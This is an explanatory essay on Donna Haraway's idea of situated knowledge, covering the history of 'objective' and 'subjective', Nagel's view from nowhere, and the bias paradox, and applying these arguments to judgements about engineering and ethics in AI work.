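# Situated Knowledge: Haraway's Challenge to the Objective/Subjective Divide and Its Use in Technical Work

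## What do "objective" and "subjective" mean, and what was the quarrel about?

Situated knowledge is the idea that everyone knows things from a particular position, made up of their body, their instruments and their place in society, and so has a limited view. The American historian of science Donna Haraway named the idea in *Situated Knowledges* (1988). She argued that people become objective by acknowledging their position and answering for what they see and miss from it. The usual view is that they become objective by leaving their position behind, which she thought impossible. Scholars of technology later applied her argument, which began in feminist theory, to engineering and artificial intelligence, where people often dismiss a judgement by calling it "subjective".

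Whether that is fair depends on what the word means, and it means several things.

### Four meanings and a cold room

Suppose the air in an office in January is 17 degrees Celsius. Ana is cold, but Ben, at the next desk, says the room is fine.

The room would still be 17 degrees if everyone went home. Its temperature is objective in the sense that it doesn't depend on anyone's mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives room temperature as one example of this. The matching sense of "subjective" covers whatever exists only in someone's experience, like Ana's chill. Calling her chill subjective in this sense is not a criticism, because Ana really is cold and anyone who denied it would be wrong.

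Now suppose Ben pays the heating bill. His "fine" becomes suspect because he has a reason to want it to be true. When people call a referee objective, they mean the referee has no such stake or doesn't let it affect decisions. In this sense, "subjective" means biased and is a criticism.

Ana and Ben could stop arguing and agree to hang up a thermometer, wait ten minutes and read it. A method is objective in this sense if it gives the same answer whoever follows it, and subjective if the answer depends on who does the work, as it would if they took turns putting a hand to the wall. With the thermometer, Ben's bill no longer affects the answer. But the procedure only ensures that its users agree. If the thermometer hangs over the radiator, Ana and Ben will both read 22 even though the rest of the room is colder.

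A claim can also be objective in the sense that it has survived a group's criticism. In the office, a third colleague, who sits by the window, might point out where the thermometer hangs. Someone else might fetch a second one, and the cleaner might mention that the heating goes off at six. If a claim about the room survives all this, its objectivity belongs to the group and its habits of arguing more than to any single member. The opposite is one person's untested say-so. The value of the testing depends on who is around to object, and without the colleague by the window, the office might have gone on believing that the room was 22 degrees.

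Something is often objective in one of these senses but not in another. Ben may have no stake in the matter and still misjudge the room because he has a fever. Ana's chill matters more for the later argument. It is subjective in that it depends on a mind, but Ana can report it without bias, a manager can ask all the staff the same question in the same words, and anyone who doubts the answers can check who is wearing a coat. It is easy to mistake dependence on someone's experience for mere bias, because "subjective" can mean either. The reading of 17 degrees also doesn't settle whether people can work in the room.

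The historian of science Lorraine Daston (1992), in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, called current usage of the word *objectivity* "hopelessly but revealingly confused". People shift without noticing from objective truth to objective procedures to an objective manner. She pointed out that holding back one's emotions has no obvious connection to the ultimate structure of reality, and asked how such different things came to share a word.

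### How the words changed places

The meanings of "objective" and "subjective" have changed. In medieval philosophy, Daston writes, "objective" described objects of thought. A unicorn would have existed objectively, because someone could think of it. Daston and her fellow historian Peter Galison found this older sense in an eighteenth-century dictionary: a thing exists objectively "when it exists no otherwise than in being known". The line also appears in First Things' *Objectivity*, a short notice of their 2007 book. Most people today would call that kind of existence subjective. When Bishop Berkeley wrote in 1744 that the real and the objective natures of phenomena are the same, he was making a substantive claim, because "objective" still meant "as perceived".

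Immanuel Kant revived "objective" as a technical term for the conditions that make experience possible. In 1817 the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, creatively misunderstanding Kant, brought the word back into English philosophy. He used "objective" for nature and "subjective" for the self or intelligence, a division modern readers will recognise. "Subjective" was still not a criticism, and Coleridge thought the prejudice was our instinctive belief in things outside us.

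"Subjective" became a reproach in nineteenth-century science. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces this change through scientific atlases, the large picture books from which anatomists, botanists and astronomers learn what a normal liver or a typical plant looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers chose or composed the typical specimen and were proud of the judgement it took. By the later nineteenth century, scientists saw that judgement as a temptation. They turned to photographs and self-recording instruments, under the watchword "Let nature speak for itself". Daston and Galison call this ideal mechanical objectivity. It requires scientists to keep interpretation out of the record, by machine where possible and by self-restraint where not.

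Its oddest consequence appears in a case Galison describes in his chapter of Padovani, Richardson and Tsou (2015), *Objectivity in Science*. In the 1850s the Leipzig physiologist Otto Funke published drawings of what he saw through his microscope, including yellowed edges and distorted corners that he knew came from the optics and the sample preparation. Leaving them out would have made the drawings more accurate, but he thought it would have been less honest, because it meant imposing what he knew on what he saw. Later scientists partly gave up this restraint and relied on trained judgement, the expert's practised ability to recognise patterns and discount the flaws of the apparatus.

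Daston and Galison argue that every form of objectivity is shaped by the part of the person it tries to suppress. Mechanical objectivity was meant to suppress interpretation, with little concern for personal quirks. Removing those quirks, and whatever else differs from one observer to the next, was the aim of a different ideal, which Daston calls aperspectival objectivity. It began in eighteenth-century moral philosophy and criticism. David Hume advised the critic to forget his friendships and enmities and take up the point of view that a work demands, and Adam Smith imagined an impartial spectator who judges between two people with no connection to either. Natural scientists adopted the ideal only in the middle of the nineteenth century, once they were exchanging results across borders and levels of skill and needed findings that others could use. This ideal also had a drawback, because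 removing personal differences could mean discarding a better observation, such as a faint glow that only one observer could see.

This history rests mainly on atlases and a handful of philosophers, and Daston and Galison explicitly leave aside whether science is objective. But it shows that the demand to erase oneself from one's findings is fairly recent and arose for practical and moral reasons. Because that demand has sometimes conflicted with accuracy, a person can question it without giving up on truth.

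### Nagel's view from nowhere

The self-erasing ideal is best known as "the view from nowhere," after the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. Critics often use the phrase to describe a delusion, but Nagel used it for something he partly defended. He had set out the core of the argument in lectures some years earlier.

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) describes objectivity as a method of understanding that comes in degrees. A person steps back from a view of the world and forms a new conception that includes the old view as one of the things to explain, and can then repeat the process. In the cold office, the first step is to see that Ana's chill results from the air acting on her body. The second is to notice that the same air also shrinks the liquid in the thermometer, and would do so with nobody there, so the air's own nature need not resemble a feeling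 of cold. The third is to describe the air without using any human sense, for example as moving molecules. A creature with no skin could follow that description if it could reason and do arithmetic. Each step makes the description depend less on what kind of being gives it, and Nagel thought physics owes much of its success to steps like these.

But the final description leaves out the feeling of cold. The method was meant to explain how things appear, and it ended up dropping the appearances, which exist too. Nagel concluded that "not all reality is objective", because some facts are accessible only from a point of view, or by imagining one. In a famous article, he argued that a scientist could learn everything about the brain mechanisms behind a bat's sonar and still have no idea what it is like to be the bat. He thought people could go some way towards an objective understanding of minds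 by treating their own perspective as one among many, while remembering that the others are perspectives too. But no intelligence, however powerful, could complete that understanding. Sonia Sedivy (2009), in *Nagel*, finds the same warning in his 1986 book, that objectivity is a way of explaining things and goes wrong when people turn it into a test of what is real.

Some critics rejected Nagel's inference that reality has a subjective part. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books imagined someone who studies Paris in great detail from a distance and is still surprised on first arriving. Nobody would infer from this that the world contains an additional item, the subjective side of Paris, and the reviewer asked why we should infer one for minds. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a related worry in *A Passion for the Beyond*. If objectivity is a style of understanding, it is unclear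 what it could mean to say that part of reality isn't objective. Both objections bear on Nagel's claim about what exists. They do much less damage to his weaker claim about understanding, the one that matters for situated knowledge, that a detached account can be true and useful and still leave out something that a person in the right position knows.

Two years after Nagel's book, Haraway criticised what she called a "conquering gaze from nowhere". She used the term "god trick" for the pretence of seeing everything from no position at all. None of her notes cites Nagel, and the criticism would not have fitted him well, since he insisted that the detached view can never be complete. But Haraway distrusted detachment itself, whereas Nagel thought it improves our understanding up to a point.

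### The quarrel of the 1980s

Much of the background to her distrust lies in science and technology studies, the field that examines how people make scientific knowledge and technical systems in practice. One of its landmark cases is the sociologist Harry Collins's 1985 study of physicists who had tried to detect gravitational waves in the 1970s. To know whether a detection was correct, they had to know that the detector worked, but to know that, they had to know that its detections were correct. Collins held that the physicists escaped this circle through factors such as careers, the interests of their community and hopes for future work, though he did not think this made the results arbitrary. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, replied that calibration and checks for error allow reasoned judgement to settle such disputes. Collins answered that "reasonable" is itself a social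 category.

Feminists who studied science had a stake in the quarrel because scientists had long presented unflattering accounts of women as objective fact. Haraway's favourite counterexample came from primatology, the study of apes and monkeys. Over the previous couple of decades, primatologists, many of them women, had stopped describing female animals as largely passive and begun describing them as active. There were three ways to explain this change.

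Strong social constructionists held that scientific claims are moves in a contest for power, and that insiders have no privileged view of the truth. If they were right, the only thing to be said for the new account of female primates was that it had won the argument.

Standpoint theorists, among them the political theorist Nancy Hartsock, took from Marxism the idea that people in a subordinate position can come to know certain things better than those above them, if they examine that position critically. They would expect women in the field to notice things their male colleagues had no occasion to notice. Kukla (2008) describes the approach as keeping the idea of objective truth and adding that some standpoints give better access to it.

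Feminist empiricists stayed closest to the views of working scientists. They held that sexist science was bad science, and that scientists could fix it by applying their own standards more strictly. On this view, the old picture of females as passive came from poor observation, and better observation had corrected it.

Haraway had been drawn to the constructionist answer but had come to fear it. It was a strong tool against hostile science, but it undermined the new primatology as easily as the old. She complained that feminists had unmasked objectivity and ended up with "one more excuse for not learning any post-Newtonian physics". Her complaint also came partly from her training. She had started in biology before becoming a historian of science, and she joked that too much time at a microscope in early adulthood had left her with some loyalty to cells. When she wrote the essay, she was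 finishing *Primate Visions*, her history of primatology.

Haraway's essay began as a reply to *The Science Question in Feminism* (1986), in which the philosopher Sandra Harding described feminists as wanting two things that seem to exclude each other. They wanted a "successor science" that would give a better account of the world than existing science does, and they wanted a postmodern respect for many local knowledges that no single account could absorb. Haraway presented her commentary in San Francisco in March 1987, at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association's Western Division, and published a reworked version in the journal *Feminist Studies* in the autumn of 1988. She accepted Harding's diagnosis and agreed that feminists needed both things. She wrote that in trying to reach a usable idea of objectivity, they had been climbing a greased pole while holding on to both of its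 ends. She proposed changing the metaphor to vision, the sense that feminist writers had most often blamed for the problems with objectivity.

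## What did Haraway argue in "Situated Knowledges"?

Haraway's essay is on pages 575 to 599 of *Feminist Studies*. She discusses what a usable idea of objectivity would have to do, and after six pages she turns to vision.

### Two poles and three demands

Haraway placed radical constructivism at one end of her greased pole and what she called feminist critical empiricism at the other (p. 580). Constructivism had taught her that scientists' official descriptions of their method are a bad guide to how they work (p. 576), and she never gave up that lesson. But it also left feminists able to talk about reality with no more confidence than they allowed the Christian Right on the Second Coming (p. 577). It had a practical drawback too, because if engines are only texts, feminists have a reason to drop their old practice of repairing their own cars (p. 578).

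The empiricists still believed in a real world, and Haraway agreed with them that feminists must insist on a better account of it (p. 579). On the empiricist side, she worried about any doctrine of objectivity that hides how people produced a result just when someone might have to answer for it. She also worried about one language becoming the standard into which everyone else has to translate, which she called reductionism and compared to money under capitalism (p. 580).

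Haraway asked feminists to do three things at once (p. 579). They had to accept that every claim to knowledge, and every person who makes one, has a history and could have turned out differently. They also had to critically examine their own ways of making meaning, and to keep "a no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world". She called the combination both contradictory and necessary. It looks contradictory because a claim's history can seem to explain it without reference to the facts. The demand for self-criticism means feminists cannot explain their opponents' beliefs by history and their own by the evidence.

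### What eyes and cameras leave out

Many feminists distrusted vision because it lets a person study something from a distance while staying out of sight. Haraway agreed that powerful people had used it that way (p. 581). But she thought these people relied on a mistaken idea of seeing, in which the viewer's body and equipment don't affect what the viewer sees.

Her example was a book marking the centenary of the National Geographic Society (p. 582), which ends with chapters on outer space and "inner space". Technicians had reassembled the pictures of the outer planets from digital signals and enhanced their colours. They had made the pictures of immune cells and viruses with lasers and electron microscopes, using radiation that human eyes don't normally perceive. The book presents these images both as plain records of what is there and as heroic feats of engineering. These descriptions are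 hard to reconcile, because making a picture of a planet this way involves choosing its colours and framing, and other choices would have produced a different picture. The god trick is to admire this work while treating the pictures as if it had not shaped them.

Haraway wrote that she had learned this partly from walking her dogs (p. 583). A dog's retina has few cells for colour and no fovea, the small pit that gives human eyes sharp central vision, but a large part of a dog's brain deals with smell. So a dog and its owner on the same path notice different things. The compound eyes of insects, the camera on a spy satellite and the sensors of a space probe near Jupiter differ too. She called all of them "active perceptual systems", meaning that each responds to some features of the world in its own way and misses the rest.

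From this she concluded that everyone sees from a particular position. Better equipment doesn't remove this limit, because every instrument has blind spots of its own. A person with good eyes, a telescope and an X-ray machine still has only three limited views.

Haraway's examples support only a claim about seeing. She says she is relying on vision as a metaphor (p. 581), so extending the claim to knowledge in general depends on how far knowing resembles seeing. The resemblance is close for a medical scan or a survey but less obvious for a theorem, and she says little about mathematics.

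She drew the moral that "only partial perspective promises objective vision" (p. 583). This sounds backwards, since people usually want objectivity to correct partial views. Suppose, for example, that a military analyst studies spy satellite photographs of a valley and reports that there are no trucks in it. The commander can only believe the report or not. Now suppose the analyst instead reports that no trucks appear in photographs taken from directly overhead at eleven on a clear morning, and that a truck under the trees wouldn't show. The analyst is claiming less, but the commander now knows what could overturn the claim, and can ask for pictures taken at night or send someone to look under the trees. If the report turns out to be wrong, everyone can see what the analyst has to answer for.

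This is close to the sense in which a claim about the cold office became objective by surviving the colleagues' criticism. Haraway adds that the person making the claim must say where they looked from, so that critics have something to examine. Situated knowledge allows people to become "answerable for what we learn how to see" (p. 583). She calls claims that come from no stated position irresponsible, which she defines as "unable to be called into account". She doesn't say that admitting one's limits makes a claim true, and the analyst could list every limit of the photographs and still mistake a truck for a shed.

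### Why relativism is no way out

Haraway argued that everyone's view is partial, but she denied that every view is as good as any other. She rejected relativism as firmly as she rejected the view from nowhere, calling it the mirror twin of total vision and also a god trick. "Relativism is a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally," she wrote (p. 584).

In the valley, a relativist might tell the commander that the analyst has one truth and the villagers another, and that neither is better. Though this sounds modest, declaring all the views equal requires the relativist to speak as if from above them all, without saying where they stand. It also has the same practical effect as the analyst's first report. Nobody goes to look under the trees, because someone who claims total vision thinks there is nothing left to check, and a relativist thinks checking couldn't make one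 account better than the other. Haraway's charge fits people who assert that all views are equal better than it fits those who merely doubt that there is a neutral way to rank them.

Her alternative was many partial accounts whose makers can be found and criticised, and who can build "webs of connections" with one another (p. 584). She called these connections solidarity in politics and shared conversations in the theory of knowledge. The analyst and the villagers could compare what they know and correct each other without merging their accounts into one. She warned against adding up partial views into a whole (p. 585).

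### The view from below

Haraway thought some partial views deserve more attention than others. She wrote that there is good reason to believe that people see better "from below the brilliant space platforms of the powerful" (p. 583). Her argument is about what people in subordinate positions have had occasion to learn. Villagers whose homes don't appear on the official map, for example, know that an official picture can leave people out, so they are less likely than the mapmakers to forget that every picture involves interpretation. She claimed only that the subjugated have a "decent chance" of seeing through the god trick (p. 584).

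She also wrote that such standpoints "are not 'innocent' positions", meaning that they need the same critical examination as any other. A villager might lie about the trucks to protect a cousin who drives one, or might never visit the far end of the valley. Haraway thought that seeing from below took at least as much skill as the most advanced scientific imaging. She warned outsiders against romanticising less powerful people's views or claiming to see from their positions. A journalist who spent a week in the village and then spoke for the villagers would be doing both.

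It follows that belonging to a group isn't enough. Haraway wrote: "Identity, including self-identity, does not produce science; critical positioning does" (p. 586). One of her reasons is that people don't have direct and complete knowledge even of themselves (p. 585). Another is that nobody occupies just one position. Gender, race, nation and class cut across one another, so a woman may have little power in her village but a good deal over the migrant she hires at harvest. Nobody is in all the subordinate positions at once, or wholly in any of them. Haraway thought that looking for a perfectly oppressed person who therefore sees everything was looking for one more privileged viewpoint. She named the "Third World Woman" of some feminist theory as an example of such a figure.

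She also saw an advantage in having a divided self. A nurse who grew up in the village and works in a city hospital can question what people take for granted in both places. Such a person, in her phrase, can "see together without claiming to be another" (p. 586).

One passage is harder to reconcile with this. Haraway wrote that objectivity is impossible from only one position, the master's (p. 587). If she meant a social class or a sex, identity would determine who can be objective, at least for people at the top. It makes better sense to read "master" as a way of claiming knowledge without admitting a position or answering to anyone. She compared this stance to God's and added, "No one ever accused the God of monotheism of objectivity, only of indifference." She also said that subordinate people can want the master's position and scramble into it. On this reading, whether a general or a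 village headman can be objective depends on how he claims knowledge.

Many people who have since borrowed the term take it to be about identity. Baptiste Lanaspeze and Marin Schaffner, who introduce the new French edition, *Savoirs situés* (Haraway, 2026), complain that people now often mention situated knowledge when they list their gender, race and class, as if these were knowledge in themselves. Haraway has similarly objected that "situated" doesn't only mean "what your identifying marks are and literally where you are" (quoted in Trächtler, 2024, *The world as witty agent*). In an interview with Lykke, Markussen and Olesen (2000), *There are always more things going on than you thought!*, she praised Hartsock and others for understanding a standpoint as something people achieve through political practice.

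Haraway's idea of position has a political side that goes beyond admitting bias. She listed questions to ask about any way of seeing, including whom to see with, who gets more than one point of view and "Who gets blinded?" (p. 587). In the valley, someone decided to point a satellite at these people, and someone decided whether the villagers may look at the photographs. Such decisions affect what anyone knows, which is part of what Haraway meant when she said that ethics and politics underlie struggles over what counts as rational knowledge. This doesn't mean that politics decides whether a truck is there. She also said that people should seek out the partial views that promise knowledge for building a world with less domination (p. 585). So her standards for choosing where to look from were whether a view stands up to severe criticism and whether it might help people change things.

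### A chart that misleads

On page 588, Haraway sums up what she opposes and what she favours in a two-column chart. The last column in this table adds a rough translation.

| What she opposes | What she favours | The contrast in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| universal rationality | ethnophilosophies | one standard of reason for everyone, or the philosophies of particular peoples |
| common language | heteroglossia | one way of speaking, or many at once |
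| new organon | deconstruction | one method for all inquiry, or a habit of taking assumptions apart |
| unified field theory | oppositional positioning | one theory of all forces, or a stand against the people in charge |
| world system | local knowledges | one global order, or what people know in a particular place |
| master theory | webbed accounts | one explanation of everything, or several that connect at some points |

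She then says the chart misrepresents her view because it makes the columns look like matching alternatives, of which a reader can have only one. Someone who simply chose the second column would have separate local views and no way to criticise any of them, which is the relativism she had rejected four pages earlier. She writes that critics of scientific authority should ask about location.

The villagers and the analyst also don't have equal power. When the villagers describe the tracks that the trucks use, the analyst turns their description into grid references and puts it in a report in the analyst's own language. Nobody translates the report back for the villagers. Haraway had this kind of unequal exchange in mind when she wrote that local knowledge is always in tension with larger structures. She also points out that webs can be systematic, global and centrally organised, as a satellite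 network is.

So she preferred to think of the columns as the two ends of a field of tensions, with people working somewhere in between. She wanted partial views to join into larger ones, and wrote that the only way to a larger vision is "to be somewhere in particular" (p. 590). She opposed the military dream of a perfectly known world, not physics, and said that opponents of science caricature physics and mathematics as exact and very simple (p. 589). She called the military dream the "Star Wars paradigm", after the popular name for President Reagan's plan to shield the United States from nuclear missiles.

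### The object of knowledge as an actor

The essay is mainly about the people who know things until its last part (pp. 591–596), which is about the things they know and contains Haraway's most unusual claim.

Haraway began from a difficulty feminists had with biology. If biological sex is a fixed fact that scientists discover, it threatens to determine what women can be. But if it is only a product of how people talk, feminists lose the body "as anything but a blank page for social inscriptions" (p. 591). She thought both views assume that the knower is active and the thing known is passive (p. 592), whether a scientist discovers it or society gives it meaning. She proposed picturing the object of knowledge "as an actor and agent" instead.

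This is plainly right in the study of people. The truck drivers in the valley may learn when the satellite passes and start driving at night. An analyst who treats the valley as a static scene will then get it wrong, partly because the drivers are reacting to being watched. Haraway wrote that social scientists can avoid gross error only by taking into account the agency of the people they study (pp. 592–593).

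But she wanted the point to hold for every science, including those that study cells or atoms, where its meaning is less clear. The sociologist Bruno Latour counts anything that makes a difference to a course of action as an actor, even a hammer. Trächtler raises the objection that, in this sense, it is true but unsurprising that microscopes and laboratory pigs take part in research. Trächtler replies that people who treat nature as passive find it easier to exploit both nature and the people they class with it. Trächtler adds that Haraway meant something stronger than taking part, because she thought the world can resist and surprise the people who study it. Haraway represented this with Coyote, the trickster in stories told by Native Americans of the Southwest. Scientists who think of the world as Coyote give up the hope of mastering it but keep trying to describe it faithfully, and they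 expect it to fool them (pp. 593–594). Haraway later acknowledged that white feminists' borrowing of Native American symbols deserves suspicion.

Trächtler illustrates the idea with a 1922 experiment that the theorist Karen Barad had discussed. In Frankfurt, the physicists Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms between magnets towards a glass plate, expecting the beam to split and leave two traces. Gerlach saw nothing on the plate. As the story goes, the traces appeared only when Stern came close. Stern was badly paid and smoked cheap cigars high in sulphur, and his breath turned the invisible silver into black silver sulphide. Barad redrew the standard diagram of the experiment with the cigar in it.

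The story supports a modest version of Haraway's claim, since the discovery depended on a reaction between silver and sulphur that nobody had planned. But silver doesn't need a will to react this way, and a physicist who believes that science describes a ready-made world can tell the story just as well. Trächtler's political reply gives a reason to take care with how people talk about nature, though it doesn't show that atoms are agents.

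The claim is stronger as a statement about where scientific accounts come from. Haraway wrote, "The world neither speaks itself nor disappears in favor of a master decoder" (p. 593). This contradicts both the nineteenth-century atlas makers, who wanted nature to speak for itself, and anyone who thinks that the expert's reading is all there is. She compared research to a conversation in which the parties have unequal power. Her main example was the new account of female primates (p. 594).

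She then said that her approach "is not a version of 'realism'" (p. 593), although she had earlier asked for faithful accounts of a real world (p. 579). By realism she seems to have meant the view that things come with their boundaries already drawn and a good account copies them. "Objects are boundary projects," she wrote (p. 595). To explain how the boundaries arise, she borrowed from the feminist scholar Katie King, who had described literature as emerging where art, business and technology meet. Haraway thought that the bodies biologists study emerge in a similar way, from research, writing, medical and other business practices, and imaging technology (pp. 595–596). She called such a body a "material-semiotic actor", meaning something physical that also plays an active part in producing meanings.

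This can be read in a weaker or a stronger way. On the weaker reading, if the commander wants to know how many vehicles are in the valley, people decide for their own purposes whether a tractor or a handcart counts, but after that there are four vehicles or five, whatever anyone would like. So an account can still be faithful to what is there. On the stronger reading, nothing has a boundary until someone maps it. Some of Haraway's sentences suggest this, such as "'objects' do not preexist as such" (p. 595), but it would make it hard to say what a faithful account is faithful to. The rest of her argument needs only the weaker reading.

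Her later remarks mostly fit the weaker claim too. In a 2019 interview with Logic, *A Giant Bumptious Litter*, she said that laboratory organisms are "made but not made up". She also recalled a biologist who took her and Latour aside at a conference in Brazil and asked whether they believed in reality. She was shocked that anyone would make it a question of belief, and said that what matters is testing whether things hold. She denied ever having thought that truth depends on a person's perspective, but conceded that she and her allies had left themselves open to the charge that they thought all truth was socially constructed. A more sympathetic reader, the reviewer in Times Higher Education's *In and out of this world*, took her to accept that the nonhuman world exists and that people can know it. On this reading, she was rejecting a false choice between realism and relativism.

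### The argument in steps

Haraway doesn't make it easy to summarise her. She told Lykke and colleagues that she likes a sentence to have questioned itself by the time it ends, and that she tries to make the bottom line harder to fix. But she also said, laughing, that her texts are full of arguments. The argument of this essay goes roughly like this:

1. Every way of seeing, with eyes or with instruments, picks up some things and misses others (pp. 582–583).
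2. Knowing is like seeing in this respect. People always know things through some body, with some equipment and from some place in society (pp. 581–583, 589).
3. So nobody knows the world from nowhere, or from everywhere equally (pp. 582–584).
4. Other people can hold someone to account for a claim only if they can find out where it was made from (p. 583).
5. Someone who claims to see everything hides their position, and so does someone who declares all positions equal. Neither can be held to account (pp. 583–584).
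6. People get better accounts of the world by criticising and connecting partial views, and by letting the world surprise them (pp. 584, 590, 593–594).
7. So people are objective when they acknowledge their position, answer for what they see from it and connect their view with the views of others (pp. 583, 586, 590).

A relativist could accept the first three steps. The steps about accountability and criticism separate Haraway from relativism, and they are also where critics ask whether she is still describing objectivity. Her preference for the view from below isn't in the list because the conclusion doesn't depend on it. That preference is advice about where to look first for criticism that people in power are likely to miss.

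Haraway rejects less than the essay's tone suggests. She rejects the "splitting of subject and object" (p. 583), the idea that a knower can be separate from what is known and from the means of knowing it. She also rejects knowledge that no one is accountable for. "Only the god trick is forbidden," she writes (p. 589). She keeps the word "objectivity" and the goal of "better accounts of the world, that is, 'science'" (p. 590).

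She seems to hold much the same view now. In the Praemium Erasmianum Foundation's *Acceptance Speech*, her address on receiving the Erasmus Prize in 2025, she honoured Sandra Harding, who had died that year, and praised her idea of "strong objectivity" as a way to ground knowledge in less biased practices. In January 2026, in Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, "Oddkin" & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind*, she described situated knowledges as understandings of a world in which people are embedded and to which they are accountable. She traced the idea to her first teaching job, in Honolulu in the early 1970s, when the American military was making the Vietnam War an electronic one. Her students were majoring in subjects like fashion design and tourism management, and most would never be scientists. She thought it was her job to help them understand the systems around them,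 and she rejected, then and later, the idea that the answer was to oppose technology.

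## If all knowledge is situated, can anything be objective?

Haraway's argument runs to twenty-five pages, but people who use it now often do so in a sentence. David Gray Widder, who trained in computer science, uses it in a footnote in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024). He had interviewed technologists who saw engineering as objective and ethics as subjective, and he wanted to explain what was wrong with that view.

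He starts from dictionary definitions. Objective phenomena are "external to or independent of the mind", and subjective ones have their source in it. He then cites Haraway for the claim that all knowledge is situated and embodied "and thus not independent of the mind". So he rejects the dichotomy, though he grants that it is a social reality for many people. In steps:

1. Something is objective if it is independent of the mind.
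2. All knowledge is situated and embodied, so no knowledge is independent of the mind.
3. So we should reject the division between objective and subjective.

### From knowing to what is known

The definitions are about phenomena, such as the temperature of a room, while the second step is about knowledge, which is a state a person is in. Nobody disputes that knowledge depends on minds in this way, because there would be no knowledge without someone to have it. Even the atlas makers who wanted nature to speak for itself could have agreed.

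Widder's conclusion also requires the premise that if knowing a thing depends on a mind, the thing itself does too. The cold office shows that this is false. Ana's knowledge that the room was at 17 degrees depended on her eyes, a thermometer and the invention of the Celsius scale, but the room would have been just as cold if she had stayed at home. An American colleague who reported 63 degrees Fahrenheit and a physicist who reported 290 kelvins would have been describing the same temperature.

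The stronger reading of Haraway, on which nothing has a boundary until someone maps it, could fill the gap, but Widder has his own reason to avoid it. He calls scientific documentation of disparities in AI crucial and powerful, and his example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's project, which tested facial recognition systems and found disparities by gender and skin type. Witnesses have cited their results before the US Congress. The results are persuasive there because the systems did worse on some faces whether or not their makers had noticed.

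Some phenomena do depend on minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* points out that when researchers study people, those people's understanding of themselves helps make them what they are. Whether a nickname used in a town is an insult depends on how the townspeople take it, and much of ethics concerns facts like this. But the nickname is an insult because of the townspeople's reactions, not because a researcher knows about them, so a researcher who thinks it is affectionate can be wrong.

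The footnote also does little to undermine the other meanings of "objective." A referee with no stake in the match is impartial, even though he sees it from one position and may miss a handball behind a defender's back. A thermometer reading can be objective even though the people taking it have different positions, because the method is meant to give them all the same answer. Haraway's argument supports a kind of objectivity based on surviving a group's criticism, since the critics are useful because they have different positions.

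### Ranking claims and people

Widder's paper contains a better argument. His main complaint is that people in technology cultures see ethics work as subjective and therefore give it less standing than engineering, which they see as objective or rational. The footnote makes more sense as an attack on that ranking.

Suppose a hospital is choosing dictation software. An engineer reports that it gets 95 per cent of words right, but a nurse from Glasgow says it hardly understands her. People at the meeting treat the engineer's figure as objective and the nurse's report as subjective. But the figure depends on someone's position too, because somebody chose the test recordings, and all the speakers were from the south of England. The nurse can test her claim by reading 200 words aloud while a colleague counts how many the software gets right. If it gets 120, her report was a better guide to how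 the software would work on her ward than the engineer's figure.

People in the meeting ranked the two claims by whether they depended on somebody's position. Both did, so that dependence can't be a reason to rank one above the other. They need a different reason, such as whether anyone has tested the claim in a way that could have proved it wrong. This argument is sound, and it doesn't assume anything about whether temperatures or faces exist independently of us.

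Tested claims still rank above untested ones, and the nurse's are no exception. If the software had got 190 words right, she would have been mistaken, perhaps because she remembered the times it failed.

Denying that one has a position can also lead to factual mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the feminist philosophers Catharine MacKinnon and Sally Haslanger about men who use their power to make women behave submissively, then observe this behaviour and conclude that women are submissive by nature. Because the men believe they are only observing the behaviour, they don't consider that they helped cause it.

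### Does the claim refute itself?

If all knowledge is situated, so is the knowledge that all knowledge is situated, which appears to create a dilemma. Either the claim holds for everyone, and Haraway seems to have known it from no particular position, or it holds only from her position, and people in other positions can ignore it.

The charge of self-refutation applies to relativists, who hold that claims are true only relative to a standpoint. Haraway argues that people always make claims from a standpoint, which doesn't make the truth of those claims relative. The sentence "Every sentence is in some language" applies to itself, since it is in English, but a French speaker can't dismiss it as true only for English speakers. In the same way, someone can discover from one particular place that everyone sees from some particular place.

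This reply relies on a difference between where a claim comes from and whether it is right. Anyone who uses it to defend Haraway can't also use the footnote argument, which doesn't account for that difference.

Some of Haraway's admirers try to do without the idea of truth. In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021) apply feminist theory of knowledge to machine learning and say that the theory isn't completely relativistic. Following Sandra Harding, they write that we can call some views "less false" even if we can't speak of truth. But if it is false that the office is at 22 degrees, then it is true that the office isn't at 22 degrees. So we can't keep the idea of falsehood without the idea of truth, though we can give up hope of a complete and final account of the world, which may be all that Harding meant.

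Haraway didn't want to give up objectivity. She asked for "enforceable, reliable accounts of things" that don't reduce to power moves (p. 580). She was less helpful about how to recognise such accounts, saying only that they should be open to criticism and that their makers should answer for them.

### If every view is partial, why is bias a fault?

The new primatologists criticised their predecessors for seeing female apes and monkeys through male assumptions. But on Haraway's account, the critics' view was also partial, so what entitled them to make this criticism?

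The philosopher Louise Antony named this problem the bias paradox in 1993. In *The Importance of Being Partial*, Antony (2022) recalls that in the 1980s, feminist scholars in one field after another showed that male dominance had distorted its findings. Many of them also concluded that all knowledge is partial and that impartiality is an unattainable ideal. Antony asks, "If we reject objectivity, how can we explain what's wrong with bias?" Heikes (2004), in *The bias paradox*, argues that this is a problem for anyone, feminist or not, who gives up absolute impartiality but still wants to call some views better than others.

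Antony's own answer is that bias isn't a fault in itself. In the neutral sense, a bias is a leaning, like that of a bent coin. Nobody minds when stage magicians use such coins, but it is wrong to bet with one against people who think it is fair.

Antony argues that without such leanings we would know almost nothing, because any finite amount of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses. Children master a language by about age four, without lessons, from hearing the people around them, yet what they hear fits far more grammars than the one they learn. They must therefore be inclined from the start to consider some grammars and ignore others. Our visual system likewise uses built-in assumptions to work out a three-dimensional scene from a flat image. Antony calls the opposite ideal "Dragnet Objectivity", after the television detective who wanted just the facts, and she thinks someone who achieved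 it would know less than the rest of us.

On this view, a bias becomes harmful when people apply it in the wrong setting. Psychologists have found that children assume the members of a category share a hidden nature that explains their behavior. This assumption works well for tigers, but when children apply it to girls, they mistake the effects of upbringing for innate traits.

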